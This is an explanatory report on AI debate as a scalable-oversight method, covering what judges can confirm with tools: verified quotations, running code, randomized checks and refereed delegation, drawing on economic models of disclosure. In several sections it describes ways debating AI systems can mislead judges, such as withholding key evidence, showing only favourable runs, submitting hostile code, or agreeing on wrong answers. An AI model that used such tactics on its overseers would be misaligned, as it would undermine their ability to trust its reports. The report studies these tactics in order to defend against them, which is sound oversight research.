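# Tool-checked evidence in AI debate: code execution, retrieval and formal proofs

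## What debate is, and what it means for a tool to confirm a claim

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides who is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge names the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. A developer would train a model by having it play many such games against a copy of itself. After training, the model can answer without a debate, because losing whenever an opponent exposed an error should have taught it to avoid such errors.

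Debate is a proposed approach to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can give useful feedback on work they cannot check. Language models learn partly from human ratings of their answers, and when raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, they reward answers that merely sound true. In a debate, a second system, as capable as the first, is rewarded for showing the rater flaws in the first system's answer.

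Irving and colleagues base the proposal on one claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. In their example, the debaters argue about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objection until one of them has no reply, so the judge never has to compare the two places in every respect. If both debaters play well, the result of that line is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue.

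But the argument eventually has to rest on a fact. A judge who has never applied for a passport has only Bob's word for the two-week figure. Irving and colleagues faced the same problem with material too large for the judge to read. They let the debaters reveal small pieces of it, on condition that a revealed piece cannot be a lie, because debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. Tools could extend that condition to other kinds of fact. In this report, a result is tool-confirmed if the judge's own tool has reproduced or checked it. A result that a debater only reports is still testimony, even if the debater did run a tool.

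### Consultancy and verified quotations

To find out whether the opponent contributes anything, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline and made the consultant defend the wrong answer half of the time, as a deliberately pessimistic version of training on human ratings. People played the experts, many of them from New York University's debate team. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant. With GPT-4 in the expert roles, there was no detectable difference (78% for debate, 80% for consultancy). *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a difference with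 AI debaters. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and AI judges in 76% and 54%.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises this literature as favouring debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue that forcing the consultant to do this can make the baseline artificially weak. They instead let the consultant argue for its own answer. They allow the same freedom in proposer-critic debate, where one model gives and defends an answer and another assesses it and may agree.

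Most of the early experiments used quotations as evidence. The judge had to answer a question about a story that only the debaters could read. The debaters quoted from the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. A match proves only that the words occur in the source. A later page may still contradict them, or they may not answer the question.

The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that the design is practical because repeatable tests of a non-expert supervising an expert are hard to construct, and hiding a text is an easy way to create the gap in knowledge. The matching is crude. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a strict text search that marked both innocent copying errors and fabrications as "unverified".

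Verified quotations did not stop consultants from deceiving judges. In the New York University study, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than a pair of human debaters did, 402 characters against 362 under the same total allowance. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer still deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. Every verified quotation was real, but the consultant could leave out evidence that mattered. In a debate, an opponent can quote what was left out, which may account for a good part of debate's advantage. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks once judges can read the passage themselves, and infer that some of the gain came from fetching evidence rather than checking it better.

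### Proposals for stronger evidence

Sam Bowman, a researcher working with groups at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, described a more demanding version in a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023). He proposed rewarding debaters according to the judge's confidence. If the judge ends up 75% sure of answer A, for example, the debater for A gets a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one. This rewards debaters for persuading the judge, whether or not what they say is true. As a safeguard, he proposed that debaters back any contingent factual claim with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the human can run to see whether it produces the promised output. In his slides, he gave the general rule that the judge should be able to check the evidence.

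The judge in this scheme may also decline to decide. One debater might answer every point and still leave the judge at 50-50 because its case has gaps. An audience member asked what would happen if both systems lacked the right theory, so that the critic found no objection to a wrong argument. Bowman replied that the judge must confirm that the evidence comes from its stated sources and that the reasoning is sound, and that a successful case would often be close to a proof. He accepted that this would make debates long and expensive and would not work for every question. He would still keep the second debater because he does not want to depend on human checking alone.

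Michael and colleagues, including Bowman, extend the list in their paper on the New York University experiments. They expect debates about computer programs to need interpreters (software that executes code) and debates about open-ended questions to need links to web pages. For unsettled science, they imagine debaters proposing real experiments for the judge to perform.

An invented dispute shows how running code could help a judge. It comes from the slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prepared for the 2024 machine-learning conference ICML, and it leads up to a theorem about how little a human judge needs to check. One debater, the claimant, says it could reverse the one-way hash function that Bitcoin relies on. A hash function turns an input into a string of fixed length. This one is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical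 way to recover an input from the output. The other debater, the critic, says the claimant is lying.

When asked for a method, the claimant talks about flummoxing the quantum primes through "centriphylation". This is nonsense, but a lay judge could not be sure of that. The critic objects that centriphylation fails 5% of the time and that the attack would need thousands of runs. If a thousand independent runs all had to succeed, the chance would be 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10²³. But the judge cannot tell whether the 5% is right, or whether the claimant could repeat a failed run. The claimant answers that its own algorithm works every time.

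The claimant then attaches a program, centriphylation.py. The critic attaches a list, inputs.txt, and predicts that the program will either fail to run in an hour or fail on at least one of its 256-bit inputs. The exchange includes an assurance that the code is safe to run. The judge reports that the code did not work, and the critic wins.

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already suggested using the tools to inspect the opponent instead. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a debate between a model called Alice and a copy called Bob, each with transparency tools, which are methods for examining the inside of a neural network. Alice can inspect an earlier version of Bob and win by showing the judge signs of deceptive or dangerous reasoning. Hubinger has doubts about training models to do this. The debaters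 would have to learn how to inspect a model, that inspecting wins debates, and which bad behaviour to look for. To practise catching deception, they would seem to need deceptive models, which the developers are trying not to create. The game also requires one debater to defend an answer it does not believe, so a rule against all deception would forbid part of the game.

Some recent work still uses no tools. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies training with rewards from an AI judge, the researchers told the judge that nobody had code execution, search or a calculator. They also warned it that a debater might cite mathematical results that do not exist.

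### Three questions about a result

Evidence from a tool can fail in three ways: the tool may not have produced the output, the output may not establish the claim, and the claim may not settle the question under debate. Quotation matching rules out only the first failure, and only for text. The check in the hash dispute rules out more than the first.

**Did the tool really produce this output?** The judge ran the program and saw it fail, so the judge doesn't have to take the critic's word for it. An error message pasted into the debate would have been weaker evidence, because a language model can write a convincing one without running anything. The judge's run must use the file the claimant submitted and the list the critic submitted, and "an hour" means little unless the parties agree on a computer. Safety matters too, because a hostile program that took control of the judge's machine could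 display any output its author wanted. If the judge relies on a debater's assurance that the code is safe, the result still depends on that debater's word, so a careful judge would run the code on an isolated machine.

The output establishes the critic's narrow prediction, because a single failure on the list is enough to confirm it. The same failure refutes the claim that the algorithm works every time. If the program had handled every string on the list, the result would have been weaker evidence, because it would have shown only that the program works on those strings.

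The judge, however, learns nothing about the algorithm from some failures. The program might stop because the judge's computer lacks a software library. The critic might also have listed a string that no permitted input produces, which would defeat any method. The critic can rule out this second problem by choosing secret inputs, hashing them, listing the results, and revealing the secrets after the run, so that the judge can hash each one and compare. The judge could check a success just as easily by hashing whatever the program returned.

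**Does the claim settle the question under debate?** In this example, it does so only with an added assumption. The debaters were arguing about whether the claimant could reverse the hash function, but the run established only that one program failed on one list. The claimant might have a better program, or might have attached the wrong file. A program that reversed 99 strings in every 100 would also have lost under the critic's terms, even though it would have been a very successful attack on the hash function. The judge can reasonably assume that the claimant would have sent a working program if it had one, because the claimant said that its algorithm never fails and offered this code as the algorithm. This inference about the claimant's incentives justifies the verdict against it, but gives almost no reason to believe that nobody could ever reverse the function.

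Loose wording can hide the same gap. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe physics debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019. One concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, but the conclusion about the water requires it to mean the ice and air together, whose displacement stays the same. A simulator could precisely confirm the statement about the remaining ice without supporting the argument, and someone would still have to notice that the argument needs a different statement.

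### Who runs the tool, and who chooses the input

In both Bowman and the ICML slides, the judge runs the code. In the quotation experiments, the experimenters' software did the matching, so it served as a third party that the judge had no reason to suspect. Hubinger gives the tool to a debater, so unless the judge can repeat the inspection, the judge has only Alice's word for what she finds in Bob's internals. Even repeating it might not be enough, because such findings need interpretation. In the same survey, Hubinger warns that it could be very difficult to make transparency tools robust against a deceptive model that is trying to trick them.

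Running a tool correctly doesn't ensure that its inputs were well chosen. A debater who picks the test cases for its own program can pick only those the program passes, so the judge can reproduce every result exactly and still be misled. In the hash dispute, the critic chose the inputs and was looking for a failure, so a pass is stronger evidence.

When a program's results vary from run to run, a debater can mislead the judge by showing only the run that hurts its opponent. Barnes and colleagues let a debater cross-examine a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate and show the judge the exchange. The debater may ask perhaps ten times and show the most useful answer. This rule makes sense for catching an opponent who changes its story, but it is unfair when applied to an unreliable program. If a sound program crashes by chance in one run out of ten, ten independent runs produce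 at least one crash about 65% of the time. A judge who sees only the crash learns very little, even though the output is genuine.

The judge could instead draw the inputs at random. If a program passes 100 random tests, the judge can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3% of inputs drawn the same way. Random tests often miss rare failures, though, and a critic who understands the program may know which input would expose one.

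## Which claims a tool can settle cheaply

How much a check proves depends mostly on the form of the claim. A judge can confirm that a program returns 7 on a given input by running it once, but to confirm that the program is correct, the judge would have to run it on every possible input or find some other kind of proof. The table sorts eight kinds of claim by what a judge's tool can do for each. It counts only the judge's effort, not the debaters' effort in finding the evidence.

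| Claim | Tool | Cost of a check | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation is right | Calculator or script | At most the cost of repeating the calculation, sometimes far less | That the starting figures are right and that this was the calculation to do |
| A program gives a certain output on a given input | A run on an isolated machine | One run | What the program does on any other input |
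| A counterexample exists | A run on the case that a debater names | One run, plus a check that the output is wrong | How common such failures are |
| No counterexample exists | Random tests, a run on every input, or a formal proof | About 3,000 passed tests to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000; a run on every input is practical only when there are few | After random tests: rare failures, and failures on inputs an opponent would choose |
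| A document contains certain words | Text search | Almost nothing | That the words are true and that nothing else in the document qualifies them |
| The contents of a document are true | No single tool; independent sources, the original data or a new measurement | From minutes of searching to a new experiment | That the sources do not share an error |
| A formal statement is a theorem | A proof kernel, the small trusted program in a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a formal proof | Usually little, compared with finding the proof | That the formal statement means what the debaters meant |
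| One thing causes another, or one option is better | For causes, a controlled experiment; for values, none | Often weeks or more | Whether the effect holds elsewhere, and which outcomes matter |

The argument over whether a passport would arrive in time for a trip to Bali includes claims from several of these rows. A search can confirm that the passport office's website lists two weeks for expedited service. The judge would need records of recent applications to learn whether the office meets that estimate. Even if the passport were certain to arrive in time, whether Bali is the better holiday would still depend on what the traveller wants.

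Causal claims are easy to mistake for calculations. Suppose a debater argues that a lower speed limit cut a city's road deaths by a fifth. A script can confirm that deaths fell from 50 to 40, a 20% drop. But those two figures don't show how many people would have died under the old limit, and a count of that size often changes by ten from one year to the next by chance.

### One failure against a thousand passes

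A counterexample is one concrete case that shows a general claim to be false. If a debater claims that a sorting program is correct and the critic names a list that the program leaves out of order, one run is enough to reject the claim. The judge must be able to recognise a wrong output, which is easy when a sorting program returns 3, 1, 2. If the program forecasts next month's rainfall, running it shows only the forecast, and the judge can't tell whether it is wrong until the month is over.

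Passed tests are much weaker evidence. If a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs from which the judge draws its tests, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 straight passes, the judge can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, meaning that a program with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires about three million straight passes.

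The bound applies only to inputs drawn the way the judge drew them. If someone has planted a fault that only one 64-bit input triggers, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a thousand random tests have about 5 chances in 10¹⁷ of hitting the right one. A critic who has found the trigger by reading the code can demonstrate the fault in one run. An attacker who knows the trigger could make the program fail on every run, and the judge's thousand passes are no evidence against this.

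When a program has few possible inputs, the judge can try them all. A 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, and testing them all at a million runs per second takes 72 minutes. At the same speed, testing every 64-bit input would take more than half a million years.

The asymmetry also depends on how strong the claim is. If the debater claims only that a program is right on 99% of inputs, one failure does not refute the claim. Ten failures in 100 random tests would be strong evidence against it, since a program with a 1% failure rate would do that badly in fewer than one in a million such sets of tests. Ten failures chosen by a critic would mean very little, because even a program that is right 99% of the time may fail on thousands of inputs. The judge should therefore let the critic choose the inputs when the claim is about every input, and draw them at random when the claim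 is about a rate.

### A random check that works against an opponent

For a few problems, mathematicians have found random checks that catch any error with a known probability, even an error an opponent designed to be hard to find. The standard example is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A debater submits a matrix C and claims that it is the product of A and B, where all three have n rows and n columns.

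With n = 10,000, C has 100 million entries. Each entry takes 10,000 multiplications by the textbook method, so recomputing the whole table takes about 10¹². With 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, the judge could recompute a sample of only 30,000 entries, which would have a 0.03% chance of catching the error if a single entry in the table is wrong.

In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much better use for the same amount of work. The judge tosses a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. Multiplying a table by a list takes n² multiplications, or 10⁸ here, so the three steps take about 3 × 10⁸. The two final lists always agree if C is the true product, and they differ at least half the time if C is wrong anywhere.

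A small example shows where the one-half comes from. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a debater submits a table with 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 1), the judge gets (41, 93) by multiplying r by B and then by A, but (41, 94) from the submitted table, so the error is exposed. The list (0, 1) also exposes it, but the other two lists, (1, 0) and (0, 0), do not, because they multiply the wrong entry by zero.

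The same argument works in general. Suppose the entry in column j of some row of C is off by d. Once the judge has tossed every coin except the one for column j, the total discrepancy in that row can take only two values, which differ by d. At most one of them can be zero, so the last toss reveals the error with probability at least one half.

Each check with fresh coin flips misses a wrong table with probability at most 1/2, so the probability that 20 checks all miss it is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The 20 checks take 6 × 10⁹ multiplications in total, less than 1% of the work of recomputing the product.

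The guarantee holds for every wrong table because the randomness comes from the judge's coin flips. The judge doesn't have to assume where errors are likely to be, as it would in ordinary testing, but it must keep the flips secret until the debater has submitted C. A debater who knew that r would be (1, 0) in the small example could put anything in the second column without being caught. The check also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers usually round, so a correct product may differ slightly from the judge's result, and a judge who allows for this will miss some small errors.

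Nobody knows a shortcut like this for most programs. Even here, the shortcut confirms only the product of A and B, not whether they were the right tables to multiply.

### Certificates and rebuttals

A certificate is evidence that lets a judge check a claim with much less work than it took to find the evidence. To show that 8,051 is not prime, a debater can offer the factors 83 and 97, and the judge can multiply them. For numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors can be beyond any known practical method, but a computer can still multiply them almost instantly.

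NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a certificate of manageable length that a fast procedure can check. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues write such a claim as ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is some x such that the judge H accepts when shown the question q and x. They compare this to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single system, which can learn to solve problems that its supervisor could not, as long as the supervisor can recognise a good solution.

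For claims of this kind, an opponent adds nothing to a correct check. Once the judge has multiplied 83 by 97 and got 8,051, the judge knows that 8,051 is not prime, whatever an opponent argues. An unopposed consultant would work as well as a debate, provided that it supplied the certificate, which here is the two factors.

A question may have a certificate for "yes" but none for "no". Suppose the question is whether a delivery van can visit 50 towns and return home in under 2,000 km. A route of 1,990 km proves that it can. If no such route exists, nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that would always prove it. There are about 3 × 10⁶² possible round trips, far too many to list.

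A single reply from an opponent helps with this kind of claim. Suppose Alice offers a route and claims that it is the shortest. If Bob knows a shorter one, he presents it, and the judge adds up the distances for both routes. If Alice is right, Bob has no shorter route to present. Irving and colleagues write this as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that there is an answer x such that, for every reply y, the judge still sides with x. The vacation example has the same form. Irving and colleagues note that two statements are enough to find the best destination if the judge can compare any two places and both debaters play perfectly.

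The dispute over reversing a hash function also fits the formula. Here x is the claimant's program, y is an input from the critic's list, and H is the judge's run.

The judge in such a debate checks only the reply that Bob makes, not every possible reply. If Bob produces a shorter route, the judge can add up its length and confirm that Alice's claim is false without having to trust Bob. If Bob produces nothing, the judge can conclude that Alice's route is the shortest only by assuming that Bob would have found a shorter one if it existed. This assumption is explicit in the theorem, which concerns optimal play, and Irving and colleagues describe the comparison with complexity classes as an analogy. Longer debates, which narrow a dispute over many rounds, extend the method to harder questions but need the same assumption at each step.

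### What a judge can learn from silence

Economists have studied when a listener can draw conclusions from what an interested party leaves out. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more the more the buyer buys. He may withhold data or report it vaguely, but he cannot misreport it. Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a law against false advertising could prevent misreporting. In the model, disclosure costs nothing, and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back.

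Milgrom proved that, under these assumptions, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. The result holds at every equilibrium in which the buyer acts in its own interest after any report and takes the salesman's motives into account. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so the salesman gains nothing by hiding it.

Suppose, for example, that quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, with each value equally likely, and that the salesman can prove it. If buyers first treat silence as average quality, 5.5, every salesman with a product rated 6 or more prefers to prove its rating. Silence then means a rating from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 prove theirs too. The average among those still silent falls to 2, so the salesman with a 3 does the same. The average then falls to 1.5, and the salesman with a 2 follows. Only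 a product rated 1 is left, so buyers can conclude from silence that the rating is 1.

A trusting buyer would stop at the first step and keep overrating every product worth less than 5.5 whose seller stays silent. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask whether competition between informed parties, who again supply verifiable information, can protect such a buyer. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. If the decision-maker lacks either the sophistication or the knowledge, competition is generally not enough. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for both.

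In the numerical example, the buyer would learn the truth if the salesman had a rival who gains whenever the buyer's estimate falls. If the product is rated 8, the salesman proves it, and if it is rated 3, he keeps quiet and the rival proves it. One of them always wants to correct an estimate of 5.5, so the buyer doesn't need to be suspicious of either. This protection fails when both parties want to hide the same fact. For example, two rival dealers who sell only diesel cars will compete over fuel consumption, but neither will mention that the city plans to ban diesel.

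A zero-sum debate between two AI systems looks like the favourable case, so there is reason to expect debate to help judges who know little about the subject. But several of the models' assumptions may not hold in an AI debate. Milgrom's salesman cannot lie and knows his own product. An AI debater can lie about anything the judge has no tool to check, and it may not know whether a program contains a fault. Its opponent may not know either.

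The most demanding assumption is that the judge knows what a debater could have shown. Milgrom calls his version extreme because it in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests a model in which the number of facts the salesman holds is random and impossible to verify, but leaves it for others to develop. That model would better describe a debater that can run a program a thousand times in private and report one run. The judge doesn't know how many runs there were, so it can't tell how many the debater left out.

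How much a missing proof should count against a claim therefore depends on how easily the debater could have proved it. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and a debater never proves a false one. If a debater with a true claim would produce a proof 95% of the time, its absence should lower the judge's confidence from 50% to about 5%. If the debater would find a proof only 20% of the time, the judge's confidence should fall only to about 44%. A debater who claims to be able to reverse a hash function could prove it by reversing a few outputs of the judge's choosing, so a refusal should count heavily against the claim. A missing proof that a large program has no faults should count much less, because such a proof is hard to produce even when the claim is true.

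When a critic offers no counterexample, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the critic finds faults that exist. Finding no fault is good evidence that the program is sound if the critic catches 95% of faults, but little evidence if it catches 20%. The judge can't learn this rate from the debate itself. A developer could estimate it by planting known faults in programs and counting how many the critic finds, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

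The judge can also infer less from silence when there is no room to say everything. Milgrom changed his model so that the buyer could take in only k of N facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the weakest one shown. If a salesman shows test scores of 9, 8 and 8 from a set of ten, the buyer learns that the other seven are at most 8, but they could all be 8 or all be 1.

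A party may not always show its best evidence. *Selected Facts* analyses a related game in which the receiver wants to accept a proposal only if its aspects are good enough on average. In the equilibrium that is best for the sender, the sender does not always reveal the strongest fact in its favour, so the receiver has to consider that the case may be better than it looks.

### A judge with one check

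A debater with a weak case may also make a full set of claims, some of them false, and hope that the judge checks the wrong one. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) analyzes how a listener should respond. A speaker wants the listener to accept a request, whatever the facts are. The listener wants to accept only if the request is justified, which depends on two aspects of the case. The speaker knows both aspects, while the listener knows only how likely each combination is and can check one aspect without error. The speaker can lie without penalty, so statements alone prove nothing. The listener announces a rule, and the speaker responds in whatever way makes acceptance most likely. The best rule leads to the fewest mistakes.

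Some mistakes are unavoidable when only one claim can be checked. Glazer and Rubinstein give the example of an employer who wants to hire only a worker who did well in both of two previous jobs, but has time to interview only one former employer. One candidate did well in both jobs, another only in the first, and a third only in the second. The other two candidates can say anything the good one can. If the employer asks about one job, the candidate who did well only in that job passes the check. If the employer asks nobody and hires nobody, the good candidate is wrongly rejected. However the employer decides, the probabilities of a mistake about these three candidates add up to at least 1.

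In another example, each aspect is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the request is justified if the two numbers add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker can do no better than to check one aspect and accept if it is at least 1/2, which is wrong a quarter of the time. The best rule is to let the speaker choose which aspect to check and accept if it is at least 2/3, which is wrong one time in six. The listener then wrongly rejects some balanced cases, such as 0.6 and 0.6, and wrongly accepts some lopsided ones, such as 0.7 and 0.1.

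Letting the speaker choose works there because a high number on one aspect is good evidence about the total. In other cases, one aspect is no evidence by itself. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a lawyer who claims that two witnesses contradict each other, before a judge who can investigate only one of them. The best rule is to make the lawyer state what each witness said and then investigate one at random. With three equally likely versions of each testimony, the judge makes a mistake one time in six under this rule, compared with two times in nine under the best rule that doesn't use chance. A judge in an AI debate would face a similar problem if a debater claimed that two long experiments gave conflicting results and there was time to repeat only one.

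If the lawyer has to show that the two testimonies agree, no rule does better than rejecting every request, which is wrong one time in three. With two aspects, the best rule never has a higher error probability than this. If a fraction δ of all requests are justified, rejecting everything is wrong with probability δ, and checking an aspect at random is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these is never more than 1/3.

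Glazer and Rubinstein's example with three aspects can be applied to software. Suppose a debater claims that a program passes at least two of three test suites, and the judge has time to run only one. The debater names two suites, and the judge picks one of them by coin toss and accepts the claim if the program passes it. If the program passes two or three suites, the debater can name two that it passes. If it passes exactly one, the debater names that one and a failing one, and the judge accepts the false claim half the time. If all eight combinations of passes and failures are equally likely, the judge is wrong 3 times in 16, or about 19% of the time, compared with 25% under the best rule without a coin toss.

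The judge has to toss the coin after the debater has committed itself, for the same reason that it had to keep its coins secret when checking the matrix product. This kind of check is much weaker, though. A matrix with one wrong entry fails Freivalds' check at least half of the time, and the judge can repeat that check until a miss is very unlikely, but a judge who can run only one suite cannot repeat the check.

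A developer who trains debaters can punish a lie more severely than Glazer and Rubinstein's listener, who can only refuse the request. Suppose a debater gets 1 point if the judge accepts its claim, 0 if it admits that the program falls short, and −2 if the check refutes the claim. With one passing suite, a bluff earns −0.5 points on average, so a debater that maximises its score should admit the failure. If the tool never errs, the mistakes disappear. Debaters that can only win or lose have no such incentive, because admitting a failure and getting caught are both losses.

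The 2004 model has no opponent, but *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) studied a small case with two debaters. Five independent facts each favour one side, and the side with the majority should win. Both debaters know all five facts and cannot lie, but the listener has time for only two arguments in total. All 32 combinations of the facts count equally.

If only one debater speaks and wins by showing any two facts in its favour, the listener reaches the wrong verdict in 10 of the 32 combinations. The number of wrong verdicts falls to four if the listener divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepts only if both of the speaker's facts come from the same group. A speaker with a majority of the facts in its favour can always meet this requirement. If two debaters instead present one fact each at the same time, the number of wrong verdicts is at least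 five, slightly worse than with one speaker. The best arrangement in this example is for one debater to speak first and the other to answer, because the opponent can then respond to what the first debater chose to show.

Glazer and Rubinstein show that, under the best rule for that exchange, the strength of a counterargument can depend on the argument it answers, even though the facts are independent and carry equal weight. People may already judge arguments this way. In an informal survey, 58 students had to counter an expert's report that one television channel was better on Tuesdays. They could use an equally good report that the other channel was better on either Wednesdays or Thursdays. About 69% thought Wednesday was the better answer, possibly because a debater who skips Wednesday seems to be hiding an unfavourable report about that day.

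Glazer and Rubinstein present this as an example and say they are not offering a general theory of debate. It still gives a judge a reason not to decide a debate by counting the facts that tools have confirmed. The five facts in the example are fixed in advance and have equal weight, but in an AI debate the debaters decide what counts as a separate fact. A debater could split one successful test into five small ones and have the judge confirm them all.

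## Proofs about a judge who checks one disputed step

Glazer and Rubinstein's listener makes mistakes because the facts in a case are separate, so checking one reveals little about the others. The steps of a program run are connected, because each step starts from the state the previous one left. If two parties agree on how a run began but disagree on how it ended, they must first differ at some particular step. A judge who executes only that step can tell who got it wrong.

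Cryptographers call this refereed delegation of computation. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) consider a client with a weak computer who gives the same program to several servers and trusts none of them. Their protocol gives the client the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one.

### The halving protocol

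Suppose a program starts with the number 3 and, at every step, doubles it and adds 1. After eight steps the right answer is 1,023, but Alice reports 1,019. Bob ran the program too and disputes her answer. The judge has time to execute only one step.

Alice first has to state the number after four steps, halfway through the run, and she says 63. Bob also had 63, so he disputes the second half. Alice then gives 254 as the number after six steps. Bob had 255, so he disputes steps five and six. Alice says the number after five steps is 127, and Bob agrees. The only claim left in dispute is that step six turns 127 into 254. The judge doubles 127, adds 1, gets 255 and rules for Bob.

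Alice could not have escaped by naming other numbers. Her account starts with a true state and ends with a false one. If she names a true midpoint, the second half leads from a true state to a false one, and if she names a false midpoint, the first half does. Bob always picks the half that goes wrong, until only one step remains and that step turns a true state into a false one. An honest Alice is safe because every stretch Bob could pick is correct.

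Each round halves the disputed stretch. In a run of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, the dispute narrows to 1,024 steps after 10 rounds and to one step after 20. The judge then executes that step. A program twice as long needs only one more round. Bob does more work than the judge because he must run the whole program to know which states are right.

The state of a real program includes everything in its memory, which may be gigabytes, and the judge can't read 20 such states. The parties therefore send short hashes of the states. In the version in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the judge guides both parties through the search until it finds a step where their hashes match before it and differ after it. One party then supplies the few memory entries that this step uses, along with further hashes that let the judge check them against the agreed hash, and the judge executes the step on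 those entries. With 2²⁰ steps, a billion memory entries and 32-byte hashes, the judge reads a few kilobytes. A liar can defeat the check only by finding two different states with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a good hash function. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on live cloud servers.

If both parties report the same wrong answer, the judge accepts it because there is no dispute to check. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) proposes to prevent collusion by paying a large reward to a party that abandons the collusion and tells the truth. AI debaters could give the same wrong answer without colluding. For example, two copies of one language model may make the same wrong guess about a program's output instead of running the program. A reward for dissent would at least give each copy a reason to run it.

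### Honest runs that disagree

The protocol also assumes that two honest runs produce bit-for-bit identical states. Computers round fractions, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two chips add the same numbers in different orders, the hashes of their states can differ, and the judge may rule against an honest party.

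Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) had to solve this problem in *Verde* to use refereed delegation for neural networks. They wrote a software library that makes every machine add in the same order. It slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, and both training and running a small Llama language model by about 60%.

The judge narrows a dispute to one training step and then to one operation within it. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The scheme replaces halving with batches of fewer than 100 hashes, because sending a few more hashes is more efficient than adding rounds. If the parties save 20 checkpoints at each level, they have to repeat less than 6% of the training run during a dispute. Because two parties do the work, the whole scheme takes at least twice as much computation as the original run, but less than ten times as much.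 Cryptographic proofs, which work with a single untrusted party, take at least 10,000 times as much.

Whether a language model's tool call can be repeated exactly depends on the tool. Debaters can replay a program if they fix the software versions, the starting data and any random seeds. A web search from last week can't be replayed unless someone saved the results, because the pages may have changed, so a judge who repeats the search and gets a different result can't conclude from this alone that a debater lied.

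### When a step asks for human judgement

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to tasks in which some steps require human judgement. One example is drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. They model such a task as a long computation that can consult an oracle, which returns answers without revealing how it finds them. The oracle stands for human judgement and any other source the debaters can query but not inspect, such as a search engine, a sensor or outside software.

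Ordinary interactive proofs do not work here because the best-known methods rely on algebraic equations that nobody can write for a person's opinion of a clause. In an interactive proof, a weak judge questions one powerful, untrusted party and can check answers that would take the judge exponentially long to compute. In the best-known methods, the judge turns the exact code of the computation into equations and tests them at random points, where a single lie is likely to show up, much as in Freivalds' check of a matrix product.

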